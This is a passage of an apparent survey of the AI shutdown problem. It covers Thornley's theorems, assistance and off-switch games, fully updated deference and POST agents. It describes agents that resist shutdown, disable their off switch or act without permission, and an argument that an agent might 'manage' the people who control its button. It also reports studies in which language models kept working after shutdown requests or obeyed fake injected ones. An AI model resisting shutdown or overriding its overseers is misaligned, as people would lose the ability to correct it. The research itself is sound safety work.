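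Call that course C, and let S be the course that matches it until someone presses the button just before the later step. By completeness, the agent considers C at least as good as S, or S at least as good as C. In the first case, it prefers to C a version of C that gives up something early to gain more later, so by transitivity it also prefers that version to S. It would therefore accept an early loss to avoid shutdown. In the second case, it prefers C to a version of C that takes more early and gets less later, so by transitivity it also prefers S to that version. It would therefore forgo the early gain to be shut down.

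The fact-finding agent shows how large the sacrifice can be. Suppose it would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, which doesn't take much patience. Suppose also that it considers a step in which it discovers nothing exactly as good as shutting down one step sooner. Then it prefers "nothing, 101 facts, shutdown" to "50 facts, nothing, shutdown", which it considers as good as "50 facts, shutdown". So it would give up 50 facts at the first step to keep the button unpressed at the second. A more patient agent would give up more.

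Developers could train an agent to be impatient, and Thornley considers this promising. But an agent that can't wait for results isn't much use, and if it has any patience at all, interfering will be worthwhile for it in some cases. The approach would work only if interfering always required a bigger sacrifice than the agent was willing to make. The theorem is about how the agent ranks courses of events, so it doesn't show that the agent will ever find a way to exchange 50 facts for control of the button.

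### More than expected-utility maximisers

Thornley notes that these theorems cover more agents than the results of Soares and colleagues, because they don't require an agent to maximise expected utility. The first theorem doesn't assume completeness or continuity, so an agent could have preferential gaps between many other things, or refuse to trade one value for any amount of another, and still meet all six conditions. If such an agent preferred the button to stay unpressed, it would try to keep it unpressed.

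The second and third theorems don't assume independence. Someone who makes the Allais choices has no utility function over sums of money, but could still satisfy option set independence, transitivity and completeness. So giving up expected utility isn't enough to make an agent safe to switch off. The agent has to violate one of the conditions that the proofs use.

### An aversion to interfering

Indifference to attempted button manipulation looks like the easiest condition to violate. Developers could train an agent to dislike interfering with the button. If interference is worth −3 to the agent in the table, preventing is worth 9.4 − 3 = 6.4, which is less than 7, so the agent leaves the button alone.

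The first of Thornley's two worries is that the aversion might not be strong enough. If the agent finds an opportunity that makes staying on worth 20, leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 20 = 12, while interfering with it is worth 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 20 − 3 = 15.4. The agent then interferes, although it never did so in training.

The aversion might also be too narrow. An agent could interfere with a shutdown button in many ways, including threats, promises and misleading arguments, and no simple formula covers them all. If developers trained the agent against each method they thought of, they couldn't tell whether it had learned to dislike interference in general or only the methods on their list. Thornley therefore thinks such training can be at most part of a solution.

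### How a request changes the agent's choice

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to using theorems like Thornley's to argue that AI might destroy humanity because nobody could turn it off. He doesn't dispute the proofs, but he points out that nobody has asked the agents in the first theorem to shut down. A dog may prefer eating something disgusting to leaving it, but prefer to drop it when its owner says so. Similarly, an agent that would rather keep running may no longer want to once somebody asks it to stop.

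One reason is that the request is evidence, since people who urgently ask an agent to stop probably think something is going badly wrong. Suppose the agent in the table concludes from the request that carrying on has a 0.1 chance of a disaster worth −100. The unpressed outcome is now worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1, and the pressed outcome is still worth 4. The agent still meets all six conditions of the first theorem, but the theorem now implies that it will help people press the button.

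The other reason is that an agent may care about people's wishes for their own sake. It might be indifferent to interfering when nobody has made a request, but dislike interfering after one. Such an agent violates indifference to attempted button manipulation.

The first of these points depends on what the agent cares about. Suppose its utility function counts only the facts it discovers. When it learns from a request that people dislike what it is doing, staying on is still worth 10, but the agent now expects people to press the button with probability 0.9, perhaps, instead of 0.5. Leaving the button alone is then worth only 4.6. If the agent can still reduce the probability to 0.1, it would give up anything less than 4.8 to interfere, twice as much as before the request.

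Thorstad accepts that defenders of the worry could assume that agents will be confused about, or indifferent to, what people want, but says they would have to argue for this. Thornley argues that it will be hard to build agents that always do what we want, but it doesn't follow that these agents will care so little about us that they carry on towards a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. That seems right about catastrophes, but it matters less for ordinary failures, where the agent thinks the people who want to stop it are making a small mistake.

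Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, published two months after Thorstad's paper, defends a version of the worry that doesn't require the agent to be indifferent to people. An agent that wants to maximise human welfare has no reason to destroy humanity, but it may have a reason to manage the few people who can overrule it. If it serves a million people, each with a welfare of 1, and ten of them control the button, ruining the lives of those ten would reduce total welfare by only 0.001 per cent. The agent would gain if it expected their interference to reduce the total by more than that.

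This argument assumes that the agent treats its goal as settled and doesn't expect people to catch its mistakes. Thorstad expects an agent to take a request as a warning, and such an agent wouldn't meet these assumptions. Clark says it is contested how often real systems will meet them.

### Goals that fit the training equally well

Thornley's theorems start from an agent that already has preferences. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to show that training is likely to produce an agent that avoids shutdown. They assume that the agent ends up with a reward function chosen at random from all those under which its behaviour in training was optimal. They then consider a new situation in which the agent can shut down or carry on, and from which it can't return to any state it saw in training.

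The proof uses the fact that an agent can shut down only once but can visit some other states repeatedly. Suppose the agent could stay in one such state for ever. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 per step is worth 10 in total. A reward function that gives 12 for shutting down and 1 for each step in that state favours shutting down, by 12 to 10. If the two rewards are swapped, shutting down is worth 1 and staying is worth 120, so the agent does not shut down. Both functions fit the training equally well, because the agent saw neither state in training.

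If the agent can reach n states of this kind, each reward function that makes it shut down has n counterparts that make it carry on. At least n/(n + 1) of the possible reward functions therefore make the agent avoid shutdown. With three such states this is three quarters, and with 99 it is 99 per cent.

Thorstad criticises the random choice because it implies that training teaches an agent nothing about states it hasn't seen. He gives the example of someone who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time. She can steal it, kill it, use it to frighten children or walk away, but nobody would conclude that she'll probably do one of the first three just because there are more of them. She has learned from other cases that stealing is wrong. Current AI systems also learn general features of situations, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino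 one. Likewise, an agent that has learned to honour requests to stop may well do so in a new situation.

Krakovna and Kramar acknowledge the weakness being criticised. They list the random choice among their simplifying assumptions and ask for work on how likely it is to hold. Their example suggests that the assumption doesn't hold. Researchers trained an agent to play a video game, CoinRun, in which the coin was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. It had generalised consistently from its training, which an agent with randomly chosen rewards would be unlikely to do. But it hadn't generalised as its designers intended, and Thorstad's argument doesn't guarantee that an agent will do so when asked to shut down.

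### How language models respond to shutdown requests

Researchers have also tested whether existing systems shut down when told to. In a 2026 study that Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time.

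When the prompt told models to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent when the prompt added that models should comply even if shutdown interrupted the task. It fell to 2 per cent when the prompt said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same task. They concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to finish what it took to be its main goal. Its resistance disappeared when the prompt gave shutting down priority. According to Thorstad, the team also eliminated resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply, or by giving the reason for the shutdown, even though the reason was that a more capable system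 would replace them.

Thorstad considers these results weak evidence of a danger to humanity, because the study used a single harmless task and most of the thirteen models gave little cause for concern. The results also don't show that the models valued their own survival. But for Thornley's theorems to apply, an agent only has to prefer finishing its task to stopping.

Later models complied more often in a broader test. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, inserted shutdown requests into recordings of AI agents at work. They tested each of seven models on 150 recordings, with six different requests at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 trials. The models could check a signature to see whether a request was genuine. They failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of trials on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on a set of command-line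 tasks called Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4 per cent on real developers' conversations.

In a smaller experiment, the models could not check the request. Biyani and colleagues also hid 32 fake requests for each model in files and query results that it read while working. The right response was to ignore them. The table gives the results for the command-line tasks.

| Model | Didn't comply, signature available (%) | Didn't comply, no signature (%) | Obeyed a fake request (out of 32) |
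|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7 | 47.5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5 | 6.7 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1 | 4.0 | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3 | 3.7 | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 1 |

Without signatures, the models that obeyed genuine requests most reliably tended to obey fake ones too. Some apparent resistance is therefore reasonable suspicion. On the command-line tasks, 39 per cent of non-compliant responses described the request as suspicious, although most of these came from Qwen, which seldom used the signature check.

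Suspicion doesn't explain all the failures, though. In the developers' conversations, 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and learned that the request was genuine. In about a quarter of the failures there, the model said that its task came first. Biyani and colleagues warn that these stated reasons don't establish why a model continued.

The tests support part of Thorstad's objection, since a clear and verifiable request usually changes what a model does. But low rates of shutdown resistance on coding tasks don't show how a model would behave if it had much more to gain by carrying on. Thornley's worry about weak aversions is about that case.

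### An agent that wants what we want

None of the theorems shows that an expected-utility maximiser must resist shutdown. For example, its utility function could assign 1 to histories in which the agent leaves the button alone and shuts down when someone presses it, and 0 to all others. This agent isn't indifferent to interfering with the button, so the first theorem doesn't apply to it. Adding a useful goal is harder, because the agent must then weigh that goal against leaving the button alone. Thornley examines the conditions of his theorems and finds none that developers could clearly train a useful agent to violate while keeping it safe to switch off. This finding depends on what we currently know about training agents, so it could change.

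The theorems are mostly harmless for an agent that is already aligned. Suppose an agent's staying on is worth −1 to people and its shutting down is worth 4, so they want to stop it. An aligned agent that shares their utilities and probabilities also prefers to shut down. If it meets the conditions of the first theorem, it will try to get someone to press the button. This breaks the rule against causing shutdown, but it gives people the outcome they want. If people also prefer to decide for themselves when to press the button, an agent that shares this preference will leave the decision to them.

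The conflict arises only when the agent's preferences about shutdown differ from ours. This can happen because its designers got its utility function wrong or because our preferences have changed. If the reader takes up gambling, an agent that still serves her old preferences has a reason to stop her from replacing it, even though it was aligned with her when she switched it on.

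## The off-switch game

Stuart Russell and other researchers at Berkeley have proposed a different kind of agent, which tries to give a person what she wants but starts out unsure what that is. The agent learns something about its own goal from her decision to switch it off, so it can have a reason to leave that decision to her. It maximises expected utility and serves fixed preferences, so neither feature rules out accepting shutdown.

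### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the model now called an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a fixed parameter θ, which describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot only assigns a probability to each possible value and updates those probabilities as it watches her.

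Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a person acts as if nobody were learning from her. In an assistance game she has a reason to teach the robot, because she benefits when it succeeds. In an example from the paper, a woman can make two office supplies and the robot can then make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.52 and she ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips. A robot that started with no idea of θ would conclude that she prefers paperclips and make 90, which are worth 46.8 to her. She does better to make one of each, provided the robot takes this to mean that she values them about equally. Her own items are then worth 0.04 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 to her.

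### A robot with an off switch

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues apply this model to shutdown. A robot is considering an action worth U to the human, and so to itself. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The robot can act at once, for example after disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can tell her its plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

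Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a rational human | 10 | 0 | 6 |

A rational human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the robot does best to wait. The same holds for any probabilities. Waiting for her yields whichever is larger, U or 0. That amount is never less than U and never less than 0, so its average can't be less than the average of U or less than 0:

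E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

If the robot thinks that U could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than acting at once or switching itself off, even if the robot is confident that U is positive. For example, if U is 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, acting at once is worth 7 and waiting is worth 9.

The argument is a case of Good's theorem about free evidence. Someone who looks before choosing can take the best option for each thing she might find, instead of one option for every case, so her expected utility is at least as high as if she chose without looking. Good assumed that looking is free and changes neither her options nor her utilities. He also assumed that she is certain to update by conditionalisation, which means replacing her probability for each claim with its probability given what she has learned.

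For the robot to prefer waiting, the human's choice must depend on how good the action is. If she tossed a coin to decide, waiting would be worth half of −2, or −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off. This dependence is also why Thornley's first theorem does not apply. Disabling the switch removes the human's judgement as well as changing the chance of shutdown. The action is worth 10 if she has allowed it but −2 on average if the robot has disabled the switch.

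### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision 30 per cent of the time. She allows a good action with probability 0.7 and a bad one with probability 0.3, so with the original probabilities waiting is worth

0.6 × 0.7 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.3 × (−20) = 1.8.

That is less than 6 but still better than acting or switching off. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, though, waiting for her is worth 6.3 − 0.6 = 5.7 and acting at once is worth 7, so the robot acts without her permission. It would wait only if her error rate were below about 18 per cent.

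Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car can be fairly sure that it should drive there safely, and the toddler is a poor judge of whether something has gone wrong, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

"The Off-Switch Game" also models a human who is Boltzmann-rational and so makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If β, which measures how rational she is, is 0.1, she allows the good action about 73 per cent of the time and the bad one 12 per cent. Waiting is then worth about 6.3 to the confident robot, which still acts. If β is 0.2, she allows them about 88 and 2 per cent of the time, waiting is worth about 7.9, and the robot waits.

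For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derive a general formula. Let Δ be the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two choices, and let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action worth U. Then

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|Pr(C),

where π′ is the slope of π and C is the event that she overrules what the robot would have done by itself. The first term is large when the robot is very uncertain and her decisions respond strongly to how good the action is. The other term is what the robot would expect to lose if her interventions were random. If she tosses a coin, the slope is zero and C has probability one half, so Δ is −|μ|/2.

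Designers could make a robot defer more by making it less certain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Exaggerating the uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also describes a fine balance between a robot that is too certain to ask and one that asks too inefficiently to be useful.

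### When the uncertainty runs out

The robot gains less by waiting as it learns more. When the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, waiting for a rational human beats the next best choice by 6. The advantage falls to 2 at 0.9 and 0.1, and to only 0.2 at 0.99 and 0.01, where even a small delay would be reason enough for the robot to act without waiting. A robot that is certain what the action is worth gains nothing by waiting, and loses something if the human could make a mistake.

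The robot may also have other ways to learn what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge as an important limitation that her decision is the only source of this information in their game. A robot with other sources might disable its switch, find out what it needs to know and then decide. In the first example, waiting for the human who errs 30 per cent of the time is worth 1.8, but reading her letters and learning for certain whether she would like the action is worth 6.

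The Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it using the example of an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. Its designers made it care about that one human preference but failed with the rest. They hope its uncertainty about the colour will make it accept shutdown, since people left to themselves will fill the universe with things in colours they like.

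An example with invented numbers shows why this fails. Suppose the AI thinks people's favourite colour is equally likely to be red or blue. It values a universe of paperclips at 10 in that colour and 0 in the other, and it values what people would do without it at 6. Guessing the colour has an expected value of 5, so the AI would rather accept shutdown than guess. But asking people for their favourite colour and then making the paperclips is worth 10. The AI therefore resists shutdown even before it has asked, because it can foresee that it will learn the answer.

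If designers built an AI that could never reduce its uncertainty about human preferences, it would have no reason to defer when people decided to switch it off, because their decision would give it no information about those preferences. It would instead maximise the average of the utility functions it considered possible.

According to Astral Codex Ten, Russell replies that continuing to observe is also an action. The AI therefore has a reason to ask people first, unless it is certain that they would allow it to observe, for example because observing is harmless. He also objects that the paperclip AI could exist only if its designers had given zero probability to every goal that doesn't involve paperclips. If an AI's final utility function were slightly wrong, so that people got 99.9 per cent of the utility they could have had, they would probably still be much better off than without the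 AI.

Yudkowsky answers that the AI will stop investigating when gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile, even if it is still uncertain. He thinks any learning rule anyone can now write down would leave it with an average utility function far from human values. If someone found a rule that led to the right function, the AI would do what people want but still wouldn't let them correct the rule. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two disagree mainly about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nothing could correct.

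The argument about shutdown seems right on either view. Uncertainty gives an agent a reason to defer only while it expects to learn something from people's decisions that it can't learn better in another way. Whether losing that reason is dangerous depends on what the agent has learned by then. An agent that has correctly learned what the patient wants no longer needs her to check its decisions, but she may have no way of knowing that it has.

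### When the agent's model leaves out the truth

An agent can't learn something that its model treats as impossible. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at each step, infers the human's preferences from her orders, and decides whether to obey. The paper proves that if the robot's model of her is right, the best such robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys.

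Suppose a woman orders tea on 90 mornings out of 100 and coffee on the other ten. The drink she wants is worth 1 to her and the other drink 0. If her coffee orders are slips of the tongue, a robot that always brings tea gets an average of 1, while an obedient one gets 0.9. But she may want coffee when she has slept badly. A robot whose model leaves out how she slept may still treat the coffee orders as mistakes and always bring tea. It then gets an average of 0.9, while the obedient robot gets 1.

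In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed too rarely and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than robots that always obeyed. So designers who are unsure which features matter should include too many rather than too few.

The robot can also look for signs that its model is missing features. It obeys for a trial period and checks whether any preferences its model can represent would justify each order. If orders often fail this check, the robot keeps obeying. With a trial of ten orders, this improved the results of robots with missing features and did not harm the others.

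In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), Carey (2017) points out that some errors would pass this check. Suppose a bug makes the robot treat shutting down and carrying on as the same action. Whenever the human orders a shutdown, the robot counts its prediction of her order as correct. After the trial, it chooses this supposedly single action and carries on.

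Carey also describes a game in which one robot in ten has a reward function with a sign error. A safe action is worth 1 to the human. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what she wants. The faulty robot puts these two values at 2 and 54. It is uncertain what she wants, as the theory recommends, but it rates the risky action above the safe one either way, so it ignores her orders. In 5 per cent of games she therefore gets −50, which contributes −2.5 to her expected reward. Her reward in the other games is at most 2, so her expected reward is negative however she plays.

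An off switch that the robot may choose to obey doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects at least 2 from carrying on and shutting down is worth 0. If the designers instead program the robot to shut down whenever the human tells it to, she can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it starts on the risky one. Her expected reward is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

This works until the faulty robot finds a way to avoid the situations in which she can shut it down. Carey tries two repairs. A large reward for shutting down makes the healthy robots shut down too, so the human gets nothing. A version of Armstrong's utility indifference works if the robot loses something by avoiding the switch, but fails if it gains even a trivial amount, for example by using the switch's parts for something else. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module whose code people can verify,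 and that the robot should have a slight incentive to keep this module even if its prior or reward function is wrong. Carey leaves open how to build such a robot.

The theorem about waiting assumes that the robot's beliefs about the human are right, so Carey's examples don't contradict it. But people want an off switch mainly for cases where the designers made a mistake, and the theorem gives no guarantee in those cases.

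### When the agent does not want the answer, or does not trust it

Neth argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) that agents may fail to defer even without a bug. One reason is that an agent may not value learning, because Good's theorem covers only agents that maximise expected utility. For example, an agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may avoid evidence that takes no effort to get, because it could be misleading.

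To see how, consider an agent that starts from the worst possible outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of its probability. An action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −30, and the human errs 10 per cent of the time. If the agent waits for her, it ends up with at least 0 with probability 0.95 and with 10 with probability 0.45. It therefore values waiting at

−30 + 30 × 0.95² + 10 × 0.45² = −0.9,

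so it would rather switch itself off without asking. An expected-utility maximiser would value waiting at 0.45 × 10 − 0.05 × 30 = 3 and would ask. In this case the refusal is harmless. But if staying on were the sure thing and shutting down the gamble, the same numbers would lead the cautious agent to keep the decision away from her. Giving up expected utility can therefore remove a reason to accept shutdown.

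An expected-utility maximiser may refuse free evidence if it isn't certain that it will conditionalise on it. Neth thinks advanced agents will have such doubts about themselves, because exact conditionalisation can take an impractical amount of computation and any physical system can malfunction. Any such doubt, however small, makes refusing evidence the best choice in some possible situation. This invalidates a proof that agents will always defer, but it doesn't show that such situations are common.

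Neth's other argument applies to agents that do value learning. It adapts Russell's example of Rob, an AI assistant who is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's utility to Alice is equally likely to be any value from −10 to 90. Booking at once has an expected utility of 40. Asking her first and doing what she says is only slightly better, with an expected utility of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

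Now suppose there is a small probability e that her answer is the opposite of what she really prefers, because Rob mishears her or she deceives herself. Asking and obeying is then worth

0.9 × (1 − e) × 45 − 0.1 × e × 5 = 40.5 − 41e.

If e is more than about 1.2 per cent, Rob does better to book without asking.

Evidence can be worth having even if it is sometimes misleading. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended Good's result to people who update on evidence they aren't certain of. But Rob has to obey Alice's answer as well as hear it. If e is 2 per cent and Rob hears a no, there is still a 16 per cent chance that she wants the hotel, and booking it has an expected utility of about 2.8. Rob would therefore be willing to listen to her, but would book the hotel whatever she said.

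Neth argues that such cases may not be rare, because people often give misleading signals about what they want, and that even a single failure to defer could be catastrophic if it changed the world irreversibly. This is a good reason not to rely on the theorem alone. In the example, though, Rob gives up little by asking. If e is 2 per cent, asking and obeying is worth 39.68, only 0.32 less than booking at once, so asking would be the better choice if Alice had even a mild preference for having the last word.

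### When the agent knows things the human does not

The original game assumes that the human knows everything relevant to whether the action is good. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, drops this assumption and finds that an agent may do better not to defer, even when the human is perfectly rational and the agent shares the human's goals.

In one of their examples, an AI has written code to delete some files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these values:

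| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits, the human has to judge by the version alone. On 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she stops it. On 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so she allows it. The expected utility is half of 2, or 1. They do better if the AI runs legacy code at once, which is worth 1 on average, and waits only when the code is modern. The human then allows modern code on 2.0 and stops it on 1.0. Modern cases are then worth 2.5 on average, so the overall expected utility is (1 + 2.5)/2 = 1.75.

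If the AI could tell her which type of code it had, it could always defer. She would allow legacy code only on 1.0 and modern code only on 2.0, for an expected utility of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the AI can communicate everything it has observed, there is an optimal plan in which it always waits for her decision, and that if she can communicate everything she has observed, there is one in which it never waits.

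Partial communication can instead make the AI wait less often, even though giving it more messages to choose from never lowers the best achievable expected utility. The same can happen when the human knows more. This is partly because waiting is itself a message, and she can learn something from it about what the AI has seen. More information also makes new joint plans possible, and the best of these may require the AI to act alone more often. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise outside invented examples.

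In these games, an optimal plan by definition gives the human as much expected utility as possible, so an agent that follows one is not misaligned even if it fails to defer. Garber and colleagues say that failing to defer can still be worrying, because a real system's payoffs may leave out some of what people care about.

### Wanting both alignment and obedience

A person should want some of these failures from an agent that serves her well. Milli and colleagues prove that, in their model, the best robot obeys every order if and only if the human is rational. An agent therefore can't both always obey a person who makes mistakes and always do what is best for her. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, obeying the human who errs 30 per cent of the time lowers her average payoff by 1.3, from 7 to 5.7.

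Neth accepts that overruling people can be rational, and that it looks acceptable to an outside observer if the agent started with reasonable probabilities. But designers turned to uncertain agents because they couldn't write down the right reward function, and the right probabilities over reward functions are presumably just as hard to write down. In another example adapted from Russell, an agent considers stopping climate change with a method that would turn the sky permanently orange. If it is confident enough that people would approve, and doubts that their answers would show what they really want, it goes ahead without asking.

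Whether people should want the robot to obey depends on how far they trust its probabilities. Suppose the robot is 90 per cent sure that its action is good, but its designers suspect that the evidence supports only 60 per cent. If the robot is right, obedience loses 1.3. If the designers are right, acting is worth −2 and waiting is worth 1.8, so obedience gains 3.8. The designers should therefore prefer an obedient robot if they think the chance that it is overconfident is more than about 25 per cent.

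A robot that shared this doubt would wait without being made to, because it would be unsure enough that waiting is better. The designers need a separate guarantee of obedience only because the robot may not share the doubt. If an agent is wrong in a way its own model rules out, it will think the people trying to correct it are mistaken, much as a good agent does when people really are mistaken.

Milli and colleagues recommend that robots eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers make them err on the side of obedience for now. Carey's verified module would guarantee obedience only to shutdown commands. This is less risky than guaranteeing obedience to every order, because the human can't use a shutdown command to make the robot do something harmful that it would otherwise refuse to do. The human could still stop the robot from doing something good, and in the example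 of the toddler's car, the robot shouldn't obey even a shutdown command.

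## Agents that give up an axiom of expected utility

Most of the designs so far keep the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and change what the agent values or believes. Designers could instead build an agent that violates an axiom. Some writers on AI think this can't last, because a capable agent would notice that the violation leaves it worse off and correct its preferences.

### Does avoiding losses require expected utility?

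Their reasoning, known as the exploitation argument, is that an agent that violates an axiom can lose something it values and get nothing in return. Capable agents avoid such losses, so they will maximise expected utility. Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky have defended versions of the argument.

An agent that gives up completeness is supposed to be vulnerable to a money pump. Suppose it holds a ticket for a week in Lisbon with breakfast included (A-plus). It prefers this to the same week without breakfast (A), but it has a preferential gap between either of these and a week in Barcelona (B). It may swap A-plus for B, since it doesn't prefer A-plus to B, and then swap B for A, since it doesn't prefer B to A. It ends up with the same week in Lisbon but without breakfast, and has gained nothing in return.

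This pump is weaker than the one for cyclic preferences. Someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C wants every trade that leads to her loss, whereas the agent with the tickets merely has no objection to its trades and could decline either. It can protect itself by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Having turned down A-plus, it would keep B when offered A, because A is worse than A-plus.

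The rule never forces the agent to act against its preferences if those preferences are transitive and the agent knows which offers are coming and can predict its own later choices. Such an agent gives up A-plus only if it can later get something that isn't worse, so the rule always leaves it an option. The rule also can't make it choose a worse option over a better one, because if an option is worse than A-plus, anything the agent likes even less is also worse than A-plus, and the rule excludes both.

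With this rule, an agent's choice between A and B depends on what it turned down earlier. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson argues that it is irrational to let the past affect one's preferences in this way. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, replies that this hardly matters to people who build agents, because they only need agents that can make a plan and stick to it, and such agents are clearly possible. The reply seems right, but the rule has a side effect. Once the agent has traded away A-plus, it always chooses B over A as if it preferred B, so its past choices can determine what it picks between options even when it has no preference between them.

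People who defend the exploitation argument often cite "coherence theorems", but none of these theorems proves it. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem isn't about losses. Dutch book arguments show that people whose probabilities are inconsistent will accept bets that together guarantee a loss, but these arguments don't restrict anyone's preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest to proving it. Roughly, it implies that a policy maximises expected utility for some probabilities unless another policy does better in some circumstances and no worse in any. But it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

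Critics of this objection point out that some theorems connect losses with inconsistency. For example, if an agent puts a price on every swap and no series of swaps loses it money, its strict preferences can't form a cycle. But an agent that can price every swap already has complete preferences. The two sides largely agree about the mathematics, but disagree about whether earlier writers overlooked the assumption of completeness. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms also assume completeness, so they may not give an agent with incomplete preferences a reason to satisfy those axioms either. The philosopher Adam Bales has also disputed the step from avoiding exploitation to maximising expected utility.

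AI systems might still acquire coherent preferences for other reasons. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and found that larger models' choices fitted a utility function more closely. But a model that has to name one outcome can't report a preferential gap. A researcher could look for one by applying the small improvement test to two outcomes that the model chooses about equally often.

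### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley wants to give agents certain gaps in their preferences so that people can switch them off. One of his shutdown theorems shows that an agent with complete preferences can rarely be indifferent between a short run and a long one, because any small improvement to either would make the agent prefer it. An agent with a gap between the two runs would still prefer neither after the improvement. He therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length, where a run ends when somebody shuts the agent down. He calls this condition "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST).

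A fact-finding agent that satisfies POST prefers finding five facts to finding four if both runs are short or both are long. But it has no preference between any short run and any long one, even if the short run yields no facts and the long one yields a thousand. Ordinary gaps in preference are smaller. Thornley says he has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and that adding chocolate chips to the mint wouldn't change this but adding raisins would. He sees no reason why a gap couldn't be unlimited.

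Thornley defines an agent as preferring X to Y if it would always choose X, and as lacking a preference if it would choose between them at random. One apparent problem is that an agent with no preference about when it shuts down might choose at random whether to resist shutdown.

He answers that a competent agent never faces a choice between definite lengths. Whatever it does, it has to give every length some probability, because an agent that assigns zero probability to something and updates by conditionalisation can never raise that probability. Resisting shutdown might mean a 0.01 chance of early shutdown and allowing it a 0.99 chance, but both options are lotteries over the same lengths, and POST lets the agent have preferences between such lotteries.

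Thornley works out what those preferences will be by adding a condition that he expects competent agents to meet. Suppose an ice cream shop spins a wheel to choose your flavour, and you have no preference between the flavours. You wouldn't pay the owner a dollar to make the wheel favour one of them. Similarly, an agent with no preference between lengths won't give anything up to make one length more likely. Thornley illustrates this with a misaligned agent that cares only about making paperclips.

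| Action | Paperclips in a short run | Paperclips in a long run | Chance of a long run | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. An agent with no preference between runs of different lengths compares resisting and allowing shutdown separately for each length. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip than resisting in a short run and one more in a long run, so it allows shutdown.

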